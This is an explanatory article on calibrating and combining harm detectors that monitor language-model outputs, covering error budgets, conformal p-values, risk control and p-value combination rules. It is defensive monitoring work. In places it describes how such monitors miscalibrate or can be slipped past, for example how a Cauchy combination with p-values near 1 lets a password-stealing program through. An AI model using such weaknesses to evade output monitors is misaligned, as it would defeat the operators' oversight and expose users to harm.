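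For a monitor, the guarantee holds only if each detector keeps to its false-alarm rate on outputs that contain other harms. A detector can exceed its rate on these outputs and still meet its limit overall. In the running example, 875 outputs a day contain one of the seven harms other than harassment. If the harassment detector wrongly flagged a tenth of them, it would add about 88 false flags a day, which is below the 125 that a rate of 0.0125% allows across all outputs. An operator who names categories should therefore measure each detector separately on outputs that contain the other harms.

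### When each category has its own action

Some statisticians would not correct for multiple testing here. The epidemiologist Rothman made the best-known argument against it in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), and *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls his argument the clearest. Each time researchers test a true null hypothesis at the 5% level, they have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, "whether one or one billion are examined". Corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects.

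Rubin argues that a correction is necessary only when one positive result out of several would be enough to support the conclusion. A researcher might test for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. If the researcher concludes that men and women differ on at least one of the three, there are three chances to be wrong. A separate conclusion about biology has only one chance to be wrong, however many other subjects the study covers. In 1953 the statistician John Tukey gave the example of a doctor, whose response to one patient's blood sugar should not depend on how many other samples the laboratory tested that day.

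This objection is serious for a monitor. A monitor might add a helpline number to the answer when it flags self-harm, mask an address when it flags personal data, and send the code to a scanner when it flags malicious code. The fraud detector has no bearing on whether the nurse's answer about paracetamol contains self-harm advice, so adding that detector doesn't seem to be a reason to make the self-harm threshold stricter.

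Stricter thresholds can also miss many more harmful outputs. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell-shaped curve for harmless outputs and the same curve, shifted upwards, for harmful ones. If the detection rate is 80% at a false positive rate of 1%, as assumed earlier, it falls to 53% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and to 31% at 0.0125%. An operator who divided a 0.1% budget equally among eight categories would catch 39 of the day's 125 self-harm outputs, compared with 66 if the self-harm detector had the whole budget.

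Frane answers that researchers should avoid missing real effects by collecting larger samples, not by accepting more false positives. That works for a clinical trial, but an operator can't enlarge an answer that the model has already written. The equivalent would be a better detector or a second check, and the operator may have neither.

Rothman also objects that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for everything researchers observe. This objection is much weaker for monitoring than for epidemiology. The assumption may well be unreasonable in a study of real diseases, but in the running example 99.9% of outputs contain none of the eight harms, so all eight null hypotheses are true for those outputs.

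Correcting for multiple testing is unnecessary when each category has its own action and nobody bears the burden of the false alarms from all categories together. The operator can then set each category's false positive rate by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm in that category, without an overall error budget.

Rubin's own argument implies that the alarm-if-any rule needs a correction, because one flag out of eight is enough to block the answer. Frane gives a similar example from medicine, in which a drug could be approved if it succeeded on any one of five outcomes.

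Sharing a review team across categories also affects which error to limit, even if each flag leads to a separate conclusion. Suppose the team can read 2,000 outputs a day, and each of the eight detectors has a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the bell-shaped curves above, the detectors raise about 8,000 false alarms and 531 correct ones. If the team reads 2,000 of these at random, it finds about 124 harmful outputs. If each detector's false positive rate is instead 0.0125%, they raise about 1,000 false alarms and 311 correct ones, and the team can read them all. The detectors miss more harmful outputs at the stricter thresholds, but the reviewers find more than twice as many. Sorting the queue by score and reading from the top is another way of applying a stricter threshold.

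False positives from different detectors can also add up for individual users. Suppose a service has eight detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1% and each triggering a separate action. Someone who receives 200 harmless replies a month will experience an average of 1.6 mistaken interventions a month, and may not care that they came from different detectors.

The disagreement is thus partly about who bears the consequences of errors. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, attribute the dispute mainly to differences in context and in the consequences of errors. They accept that omitting formal corrections may be defensible when an analysis has a single focused question.

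Some tests can stay outside the family. The FDA, the American drug regulator, says the exploratory endpoints of a clinical trial generally don't support definitive conclusions and so need no adjustment. By the same reasoning, a detector that only writes to a log doesn't need a share of the budget until someone acts on its flags.

### Dividing a budget of 0.1%

Suppose the operator blocks any flagged output and accepts a combined false positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms a day. The combined rate can't exceed the sum of the detectors' rates, so the operator can stay within this limit by dividing the 0.1% among the categories, however much the detectors' errors overlap.

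Dividing the budget equally gives each of the eight detectors a false positive rate of 0.0125%, or about 125 false alarms a day. With the bell-shaped curves, the monitor would catch about 311 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. Its precision would be about 24%, compared with about 1% when every detector had a false positive rate of 1%.

Equal shares make sense only if a false alarm is equally worthwhile in every category. A weighted division gives each category a share of the budget in proportion to a weight, which the operator can calculate by multiplying three numbers:

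- The severity of a miss. A severity of 100 means that the operator considers one miss in that category as bad as 100 misses in a category with a severity of 1.
- The number of harmful outputs a day. A rarer harm gets a smaller weight, because each false alarm buys less detection.
- The quality of the detector, measured by how much its detection rate rises when the operator allows slightly more false alarms. A typical detector has a quality of 1.

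The invented example below splits the day's 1,000 harmful outputs unevenly among the categories so that rarity makes a difference. The weights add up to 4,000.

| Harm category | Severity | Harmful outputs a day | Quality | Weight | Share of budget | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
| Weapons help | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
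| Leaked personal data | 4 | 150 | 1 | 600 | 0.015% | 150 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.0025% | 25 |
| Harassment | 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.0025% | 25 |
| Sexual content | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.005% | 50 |
| Fraud | 2 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.005% | 50 |
| Malicious code | 20 | 40 | 1 | 800 | 0.02% | 200 |

Weapons help is the rarest harm, but it gets a quarter of the budget, only because of its severity. If its severity were 1, it would be allowed about three false alarms a day. The severity scores are value judgements, so someone responsible for the service should set them, preferably before seeing how the detectors perform.

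Weighting changes the detection rates proportionally less than it changes the budgets. Under the bell-shaped curves, doubling the weapons budget from 0.0125% to 0.025% raises that category's detection rate from 31% to 38%. Cutting the sexual content budget from 0.0125% to 0.005% lowers its detection rate from 31% to 23%. If neither rate is acceptable, the operator needs better detectors or a larger total budget.

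The quality score can be counterintuitive because both excellent and poor detectors may warrant only a small share of the budget. An excellent detector catches nearly everything at a very strict threshold, so it gains little from a looser one, while for a poor detector, allowing more false alarms adds few detections. The budget helps most with detectors of middling quality. Because the gain shrinks as a threshold loosens, the operator should recalculate the weights after a large threshold change.

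*HaloGuard 1.0* offers a real example of treating harms differently. It places them in four risk tiers:

- Critical, such as chemical and biological weapons, where few neighbouring requests are legitimate.
- High, including violence, offensive hacking and firearms.
- Moderate, including drugs and fraud, which are seriously harmful but have many legitimate neighbours.
- Sensitive, including self-harm support and hate speech, where context matters and false positives are a heavy risk.

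The developers use the tiers to guide the training data and the choice of thresholds, but the final verdict is still "safe" or "unsafe". After training, they calibrate a separate threshold for each label. They favour catching more harm in high-risk categories and control false positives more strictly in categories with broad legitimate uses.

Self-harm shows how these aims can conflict. The weighted budget above gives it a generous share because misses are serious, whereas the HaloGuard tiers emphasise its false positives, and the harmless cases that resemble it include people seeking support. An operator could reduce this conflict by responding to self-harm flags more mildly, such as by adding a helpline number, so that each false alarm does less harm.

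Separate thresholds don't keep the total within a budget unless someone adds up the rates. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model has an average false positive rate of 4.3%. For the larger model, the rate is 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the results table. All three rates are at least 35 times the 0.1% budget. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because such benchmarks contain many borderline prompts.

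### Adding four categories

If the operator adds four categories at 0.0125% each and leaves the others unchanged, the total rises to 0.15%, or about 1,500 false alarms a day. To stay at 0.1%, the operator could divide the budget equally among all twelve, which gives each detector 0.0083%, or about 83 false alarms a day. Each existing detector would then lose a third of its budget, and with the bell-shaped curves, its detection rate would fall from 31% to 28%.

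When the budget is divided by weight, adding less important categories takes less from the existing ones. If each of the four new categories has a weight of 100, the weights add up to 4,400. Each new detector gets 0.0023%, or about 23 false alarms a day, and each existing detector keeps 91% of its budget. The allowance for weapons help falls from 250 false alarms a day to 227.

Equal division also makes each harm's share of the budget depend on how finely the harms are divided into categories. Of the 29 harmful policies behind HaloGuard, three concern sexual content and one concerns offensive hacking, so equal shares would give sexual content three times as much budget as offensive hacking. If an operator splits one category into two, the new categories should share the old one's weight, because otherwise the relabeling would take budget from every other harm.

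Tightening a detector's threshold because of an unrelated new category is awkward, especially if the team responsible for that detector has just tested it. To avoid this, an operator who expects to add categories can hold back part of the budget from the start, say 0.01 of the 0.1 percentage points. New detectors can run in log-only mode for a few weeks while the operator measures how common the new harm is and how many more harmful outputs the detector would catch for each extra false alarm.

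## Turning detector scores into comparable evidence

To give each detector a false positive rate of 0.0125%, the operator has to find the score that only one harmless output in 8,000 reaches. This score differs between detectors. A higher score means harm is more likely, but it usually doesn't show how much more likely, so a score of 0.8 may be common among harmless outputs for one detector and very rare for another.

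The problem remains even when a developer presents the scores as probabilities. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a score instead of text. Its developer, Typesafe AI, claims that the scores are well calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the inputs scoring 0.8 are harmful. Jev's scores differed from the actual frequency of harm by an average of 3.4 percentage points on one collection of prompts, WildGuardMix, and 18.3 points on another, Aegis.

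A calibrated probability also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose half the texts in a test set contain self-harm advice, and a detector correctly gives one text a probability of 80%. In the running example, where 125 outputs in a million contain self-harm advice, the same evidence would give a probability of only 0.05%.

### The same score in different groups of inputs

Even with a single detector, the same score can mean different things for different kinds of text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe data. It clusters safe responses by the model's internal activations, then scores a new response by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster.

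With a single threshold for Llama 3 8B, the detector flagged 5% of safe responses overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses, it flagged no safe responses in 71 clusters and more than half of them in seven.

Chen and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the scores separately in each cluster. They fitted the rescaling to a labelled sample that included 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the harmless responses from two subject areas absent from the training data. For clusters with few labelled examples, the rescaling stayed close to one fitted to the whole sample. Using the whole-sample rescaling for every cluster would not have helped, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

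The false positive rate on the two new subject areas had ranged from 12% to 92% across six models, and it fell to at most 4.1%. However, the labelled sample came from the same two areas, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform on a subject with no labelled examples.

### Building a conformal p-value

An operator can put all the detectors on one scale by replacing each score with a p-value. The estimate for the nurse's answer, 40 out of 10,000, was nearly a conformal p-value, which adds a small correction. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the method for any detector whose scores rise with abnormality. For one harm category, it works as follows:

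1. Collect n outputs that don't contain the harm and that nobody used to train the detector. These form the calibration set.
2. Score them all with the detector.
3. Score the new output, and count how many of the n outputs score at least as high.
4. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.

p = (1 + number of harmless outputs scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

The nurse's answer gets a p-value of 41/10,001, or about 0.0041. The correction is tiny in this case, but it makes the guarantee exact. If the new output is also harmless, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the highest and 2/(n + 1) of being in the top two. Without the correction, an output that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that a harmless output could never score that high.

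The invented figures below use a calibration set of 9,999 harmless outputs. All three detectors give a new output a score of 0.8.

| Detector | Harmless outputs scoring 0.8 or more | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | 4 | 0.0005 |
| Self-harm advice | 24 | 0.0025 |
| Leaked personal data | 99 | 0.01 |

A limit on the p-value gives every detector the same maximum false positive rate, although their precision can still differ.

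Some papers use the opposite convention for scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) treats low scores as suspicious, so it counts the calibration scores at or below the new one. An operator who used that formula with a detector that gives harmful outputs high scores would flag the outputs that look most harmless.

### What the guarantee assumes

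The method assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration outputs and a new harmless output would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. A random sample of the service's own harmless outputs comes close to meeting this assumption. The detector doesn't have to be accurate for its false positive rate to hold. Even random scores would keep to that rate, although they would be useless for finding harm.

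Exchangeability fails if the calibration outputs differ systematically from those the monitor will judge:

- A detector may give unusually low scores to harmless texts from its own training data. New harmless outputs then look extreme by comparison, and the detector raises too many false alarms.
- Benchmark texts may be easier or harder than ordinary traffic. This is why Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe blocked far more harmless prompts than its threshold was meant to allow.
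- Many outputs from the same few conversations carry less information than the same number of unrelated outputs.
- Traffic can change after launch, which makes an old calibration set less representative.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all harmless outputs, so it doesn't prevent the uneven rates that Chen and colleagues found. An operator can calibrate separately for a group such as medical answers, but then needs enough harmless examples from that group.

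### How many harmless examples a strict limit needs

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set. A limit of 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, therefore requires at least 7,999 harmless outputs. With only 5,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02%, so the detector would never raise an alarm, however dangerous the output.

A smaller share of the error budget requires a larger calibration set. The table below applies this to the weighted budget from the previous section.

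| Harm categories | False positive rate for each | Minimum number of harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice, weapons help | 0.025% | 3,999 |
| Malicious code | 0.02% | 4,999 |
| Leaked personal data | 0.015% | 6,666 |
| Sexual content, fraud | 0.005% | 19,999 |
| Hate speech, harassment | 0.0025% | 39,999 |

All eight detectors can score the same outputs, so a single set of 39,999 outputs without any of the eight harms would be enough for the whole table. If the alarms name a category, each detector's calibration set should also include outputs with the other harms.

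Leaving harmful outputs in the calibration set can make a detector miss other harmful outputs. A random sample of 7,999 outputs from the running example contains, on average, one with self-harm advice. If that output gets the highest self-harm score in the sample, a new output must score even higher to be flagged at 0.0125%, so the detector may catch only the most blatant cases.

Reviewers can prevent most of this by reading only the few hundred highest-scoring outputs for each detector and removing the harmful ones, because only harmful outputs with high scores raise the threshold. The unread outputs will still include a few harmful ones, but at 0.1% of traffic they hardly affect n. Reviewers also have to be careful not to remove harmless outputs, because that lowers the threshold and causes false alarms.

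### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

With exactly 7,999 harmless outputs, the detector flags a new output only if it outscores all of them. The threshold therefore depends only on the highest-scoring output, and another random sample of 7,999 could give a very different threshold.

The conformal guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. If many operators each drew their own calibration set, their average false positive rate would be at most 0.0125%, but some would have much higher rates than others. Bates and colleagues use a known result that gives the distribution of these rates. Let n be the size of the calibration set, and let ℓ be (n + 1) times the chosen limit, rounded down. If the detector's scores are continuous, the false positive rate for a randomly drawn calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ.

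In the running example, this gives the following numbers of false alarms for one detector with a limit of 0.0125%:

| Harmless outputs in the set | Average false alarms a day | Level that one set in ten exceeds | Chance of more than 250 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,999 | 125 | 288 | 14% |
| 79,999 | 125 | 178 | 0.5% |
| 799,999 | 125 | 141 | almost 0% |

The minimum set is large enough for the detector to work, but too small to predict a review team's workload. The combined false alarm rate is steadier than any one detector's, because high rates in some categories tend to offset low rates in others. If eight detectors err independently and each uses the minimum set, one operator in ten would have a combined rate above about 0.147%, compared with the intended 0.1%.

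A guarantee on the average false positive rate may be enough for a supplier that calibrates hundreds of separate monitors. An operator with one service and one calibration set would probably prefer a guarantee for that set, such as 90% confidence that its false positive rate is within the limit. For a detector that flags only outputs scoring above the whole calibration set, this requires at least 18,420 harmless outputs, compared with 7,999 for the average guarantee.

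Bates and colleagues obtain a broader guarantee by increasing the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every threshold at once. The operator can then choose the threshold after seeing the results. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. A limit of 0.0125% would then need about 37,000 harmless calibration examples. The larger p-values also make the detector miss more harm.

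### Setting a threshold by risk control

Operators can also choose a threshold without calculating p-values. In risk control, the operator defines an error, sets a limit on its rate, and uses labelled examples to find the most sensitive threshold that meets the limit. The operator can define the error over a whole conversation, which is useful when a monitor checks the same conversation many times.

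In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested this with a monitor that receives a new safety score after each token, reasoning step or reply. Low scores indicate danger, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. A safe sequence counts as one false alarm if it triggers the monitor at any point, so the calibration already accounts for the repeated checks.

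They compared two ways of setting the threshold. Conformal risk control adds one to the number of false alarms in the calibration set, just as the conformal p-value does, and limits the false alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. The stricter method uses an upper confidence bound and gives a guarantee for the calibration set in hand. An exact binomial bound with 90% confidence would allow only about 40 false alarms.

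### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a more elaborate method. At each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe sequence than in a safe one, and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. One version fixes the required ratio in advance (20 for a limit of 5%), while the other derives it from additional safe examples. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

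One test was to catch wrong solutions to math problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% correctly, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their limits, but the e-valuator with a fixed ratio exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B. This may be because its guarantee assumes that the ratio is exact, but in practice the method has to estimate it.

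The e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions than the simple thresholds did, but much later. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through a solution on average. This comparison may somewhat overstate the thresholds' speed advantage, because each monitor's average delay counts only the wrong solutions it caught. A monitor could seem fast because it catches only the obvious mistakes.

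Which approach found more harmful content depended on the dataset. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the simple thresholds had the highest detection rates, close to 100%. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, the e-valuator with the derived ratio did best. Detection rates on those conversations stayed below 80% with scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard. The FineHarm scores came from a model trained for that task, which probably mattered more than the choice of threshold method.

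Another test on Mistral-7B's solutions also suggests that score quality matters most. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scores from a separate checking model with the probabilities Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra computation to obtain. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to about 50%.

The simple threshold seems the better starting point for an operator with a single score and little engineering time. Unlike e-valuator, it can also limit missed harm instead of false alarms. But the limits in the test of Mistral-7B's own probabilities ranged from 5% to 50%, far above the 0.1% budget in the running example, and each monitor used only one score. With eight categories, the operator would have to divide the budget among eight thresholds or calibrate the highest score across categories.

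### How often three ways of choosing a threshold exceed their limit

Messoudi and Mansar compared three methods for systems that must either allow or block every input. They limited the share of harmful inputs among those allowed, not false alarms. They tested eight general-purpose or specialised models and a reranker on six datasets, in 47 combinations. For each combination, they set six limits between 5% and 50%. Two of the datasets concerned document searches, where the error was discarding a relevant document.

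- The naive method uses the limit as the threshold. With a limit of 15%, it allows every input that scores below 0.15, which would be correct if the scores were true probabilities.
- The empirical method tries many thresholds and picks the most useful one that meets the limit on the calibration data.
- Learn then Test, developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires statistical evidence that a threshold meets the limit. It starts with the threshold that allows the fewest inputs and loosens it step by step. At each step, it calculates the probability of seeing so few harmful inputs if the true share were exactly at the limit. It stops once this probability exceeds 10% and uses the last threshold that passed.

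| Method | Results with a measurable error rate | Over the limit | Average excess, in percentage points | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The naive method was too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. On Aegis, 60.9% of the prompts that one model allowed were harmful, although the limit was 15%. On WildGuardMix, the naive threshold for Jev allowed only 68.7% of harmless prompts, while Learn then Test allowed 96.8% and still met the limit.

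The empirical method's failure rate of about one half is expected, because the method chooses a threshold that only just meets the limit on the calibration data. On new data, the error rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. When it was above the limit, the excess was usually small.

Learn then Test found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a 5% limit. In those cases the system has to block everything. The method's 7.8% failure rate therefore covers fewer and probably easier settings than the other two failure rates. It also does not directly confirm the method's 90% confidence, because the test sets were small enough for chance to push some results over or under the limit.

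Operators should check how common harm is before copying the limit on harm among allowed inputs. In these datasets, between 44% and 67% of the examples belonged to the class the system was supposed to catch. In the running example, only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, so a monitor that never flagged anything would easily meet a 5% limit. Applying Learn then Test to the false positive rate avoids this problem.

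### Trying many thresholds is multiple testing

Trying more thresholds makes an operator more likely to accept a bad one by chance, just as adding detectors makes a false alarm more likely.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) corrects for multiple testing in a study of image classification. The system accepts a classifier's answer only if a reliability score is good enough, to limit errors among the accepted answers. Gogulapati compared five scores, with 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set, for a total of 315 candidate rules. To have 95% confidence that all the error bounds hold together, Gogulapati divided the remaining 5% equally among the rules, leaving about 0.016% for each.

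The correction requires more data. Showing that the error rate is below 5% would take 59 accepted images without an error for a single rule, but it takes 171 for each of the 315 rules. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no rule that passed. With 1,000 images, the best score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong.

Learn then Test avoids dividing the error by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that fails. It can accept a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The operator must fix the candidates and their order before looking at the calibration labels. Gogulapati's rules involved different scores, which have no natural order from strict to loose, so dividing the error was a reasonable choice.

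For the running example, the table below shows how many harmless outputs an operator needs to be 90% confident that every chosen threshold has a false positive rate of at most 0.0125%. It assumes that no output in the calibration set reaches any of these thresholds.

| Thresholds covered by the guarantee | Harmless outputs needed |
|---|---|
| One detector, one threshold | 18,420 |
| Eight detectors, one threshold each | about 35,000 |
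| Eight detectors, 100 candidates each | about 72,000 |

Testing 800 thresholds instead of one takes only about four times as much data. If the operator tests each detector's 100 candidate thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, about 35,000 harmless outputs are enough.

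## Combining the categories into one alarm for one output

An operator with a conformal p-value for each of the eight harm categories must turn these comparable numbers into one decision per output. One option is the alarm-if-any rule with a stricter cut-off. Other rules add up the evidence, so that several moderately suspicious p-values can trigger the alarm together even if none could alone.

The table below gives invented p-values for two outputs. The first is a code answer containing a program that steals passwords. The second is the thriller writer's ransom note from earlier, which is harmless but touches on several harm categories.

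| Harm category | Code answer | Ransom note |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weapons help | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Leaked personal data | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Hate speech | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Harassment | 0.7 | 0.006 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fraud | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Malicious code | 0.0004 | 0.3 |

Suppose the operator accepts a combined false positive rate of 1% on outputs that contain none of the eight harms. This is ten times the 0.1% budget used earlier, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

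### Rules that use the smallest p-value

For m categories and an overall level α, the Bonferroni rule raises the alarm if the smallest p-value is at most α/m. Here the cut-off is 0.01/8, or 0.00125. The code answer triggers the alarm because it has a p-value of 0.0004, but the ransom note doesn't, because its smallest p-value is 0.004. The rule needs no assumption about how the detectors' errors are related.

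An operator who has divided the error budget by weight can replace α/m with each category's share of α. With the weights from the earlier example, malicious code has 20% of the budget and a cut-off of 0.002, while hate speech has 2.5% and a cut-off of 0.00025. A p-value of 0.0004 would trigger the alarm for malicious code but not for hate speech.

The Šidák rule uses a slightly looser cut-off, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is 0.001256 here. The combined rate is exactly 1% if the detectors err independently, and stays within 1% under many kinds of positive dependence, where high scores tend to occur together. In the worst case it would reach 1.004%. The gain from switching from Bonferroni is just as small, so there is little reason to do it. With a budget of 0.1%, the switch would add about one false flag every two days across the whole service.

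Holm's method is useful when the alarm has to name categories. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. It flags every category before that point. Suppose an answer contains a fake banking page as well as the password stealer, with p-values of 0.0004 for malicious code and 0.0014 for fraud. Bonferroni would flag only malicious code, because 0.0014 is above 0.01/8, or 0.00125. Holm compares the second p-value with 0.01/7, or 0.00143, and flags both.

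The looser comparison is safe whether or not the first label was correct. If the output really contains malicious code, only seven categories could still be falsely labelled. If it doesn't, the first label was already a mistake, and the limit on the first step covers that mistake. Like Bonferroni, Holm strongly controls the FWER without any assumption about dependence, provided each detector keeps to its false positive rate on outputs that contain other harms.

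Holm's method raises an alarm on exactly the same outputs as Bonferroni's. Both compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold, and Holm's stops without an alarm if that p-value is too large. An operator who only blocks answers therefore gains nothing from Holm's method. It also helps little with alarms that name a harm category in the running example, because each harmful output there contains a single harm.

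### Rules that add up the evidence

Simes's rule also sorts the p-values but gives each its own limit. It raises the alarm if the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/m for at least one j. The limits are 0.00125 for the smallest, 0.0025 for the second, 0.00375 for the third and so on up to 0.01. Any output that triggers Bonferroni also triggers Simes, but an output whose four smallest p-values are all 0.005 would trigger only Simes. The ransom note comes close to triggering Simes, with four p-values below 0.01, but the fourth is 0.009 and its limit is 0.005.

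The rule's false positive rate is at most α if the p-values are independent, and under many forms of positive dependence. Detectors that react to the same wording are often positively dependent in this way, but an operator can't assume it. Under the worst possible dependence, the false positive rate could reach α multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.72 times α for eight categories.

Fisher's method uses all the p-values equally. It calculates

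−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

and compares the result with the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For eight categories, a harmless output scores 16 on average, and the cut-off at 1% is 32.0. The ransom note reaches 45.6 and triggers the alarm. The code answer reaches only 22.6, although its one small p-value is a tenth of the ransom note's smallest. The comparison is valid only if the p-values are independent.

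The Cauchy combination turns each p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π) and raises the alarm if the average of these values is at least tan((0.5 − α)π), which is 31.8 for α = 1%. A tiny p-value becomes roughly 1/(πp), so a single one can dominate the average. The code answer raises the alarm with an average of 98.8, while the ransom note falls just short at 25.8. When α is small, the cut-off stays approximately right under many kinds of dependence, so the method suits correlated detectors.

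The Cauchy combination has a serious drawback for harm categories because p-values close to 1 produce large negative numbers. If the code answer's p-value for hate speech were 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the average would be negative and the monitor would let the password stealer through. Such p-values are common when a detector scores most texts near zero, and a conformal p-value can be exactly 1. An operator who uses the Cauchy combination should therefore cap the p-values somewhat below 1 and check the resulting false positive rate.

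The results are easiest to compare as combined p-values. A rule's combined p-value is the lowest overall level at which it would raise the alarm. At a level of 1%, the alarm goes off if the combined p-value is 0.01 or less.

| Rule | Assumption about the detectors' errors | Code answer | Ransom note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (and Holm, for the alarm) | None | 0.0032, alarm | 0.032, no alarm |
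| Šidák | Independent, or many kinds of positive dependence | 0.0032, alarm | 0.032, no alarm |
| Simes | Independent, or many kinds of positive dependence | 0.0032, alarm | 0.018, no alarm |
| Fisher | Independent | 0.12, no alarm | 0.0001, alarm |
| Cauchy | Many kinds of dependence, approximately, at small levels | 0.0032, alarm | 0.012, no alarm |

### Why separate harms favour the smallest p-value

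Separate harm categories usually produce one small p-value and seven ordinary ones, as in the code answer. The seven ordinary ones mostly add noise to Fisher's sum. In the code answer they contribute 7.0, so the eighth would need to contribute another 25 to reach the cut-off, which requires a p-value below 0.000004. The smallest possible p-value with a calibration set of 9,999 outputs is 0.0001, so the alarm could not have gone off, however dangerous the code was.

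The following figures assume independent detectors, the bell-shaped curves from earlier, and an overall false alarm rate of 1%. Bonferroni catches about 56% of outputs that contain a single harm, and Fisher about 35%. If the evidence is spread out instead, with all eight scores rising by one standard deviation, Fisher raises the alarm about 62% of the time and Bonferroni about 16%.

Evidence spread over four unrelated harms more often indicates a sensitive subject than a dangerous text. A real ransom note could produce the same p-values as the fictional one, so the alarm from Fisher's method isn't absurd. But the reviewer wouldn't know which category to check, because none of the four p-values is small enough on its own to indicate a particular harm.

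Dependence is the greater danger. Fisher's method counts each small p-value as separate evidence, so if one mention of a pistol raises four scores, the pistol is counted four times. If all eight detectors were identical, the sum would pass 32.0 whenever the shared p-value fell below 0.135, making the false positive rate 13.5% instead of 1%. Even if the scores follow bell-shaped curves with a correlation of only 0.3 between every pair, the rate is still about 7%. An operator who chose Fisher's method for its sensitivity could therefore get nearly as many false alarms as from running eight detectors at 1% each with no correction.

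### Setting the cut-off from the smallest p-value itself

Bonferroni allows for the worst case, in which no two detectors ever raise a false alarm on the same output. An operator with enough harmless outputs can measure the overlap instead and calibrate all the categories jointly:

1. Convert scores into p-values with one set of harmless outputs, as before.
2. Take a second set of outputs that contain none of the eight harms. Calculate the eight p-values for each output and keep only the smallest.
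3. Sort these smallest p-values. With 9,999 outputs and a level of 1%, the cut-off is the 100th in the list.
4. Raise the alarm on a new output if its smallest p-value is below the cut-off.

As with a single conformal p-value, a new harmless output has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the first 100 of 10,000. A harmless text that sets off three detectors contributes only one number to the list, so the cut-off accounts for the overlap between detectors without assuming anything about its form.

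How far the cut-off loosens depends on the overlap. The figures below assume eight detectors with bell-shaped scores and the same correlation between every pair on harmless outputs.

| Correlation between scores | Cut-off for the smallest p-value at 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00126 |
| 0.3 | about 0.0013 |
| 0.7 | about 0.0019 |
| 1 (identical detectors) | 0.01 |

Moderate correlation between the detectors hardly changes the detection rate. Even at a correlation of 0.7, which would be high for detectors of different harms, the detection rate for a single harm rises only from 56% to about 61%. The stronger reason to calibrate jointly is that the operator measures the combined alarm's false positive rate directly instead of inferring it from eight separate rates.

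Joint calibration still requires large samples. Unless the detectors overlap heavily, the cut-off at the 0.1% budget would be near 0.000125, so the first set needs at least 7,999 outputs, and preferably several times as many. With too few, many outputs tie for the smallest possible p-value and the monitor can't tell them apart.

The method can also use a weighted budget. The operator divides each p-value by its category's share of the budget, then takes the smallest result. Without this division, weapons help and hate speech would get the same cut-off.

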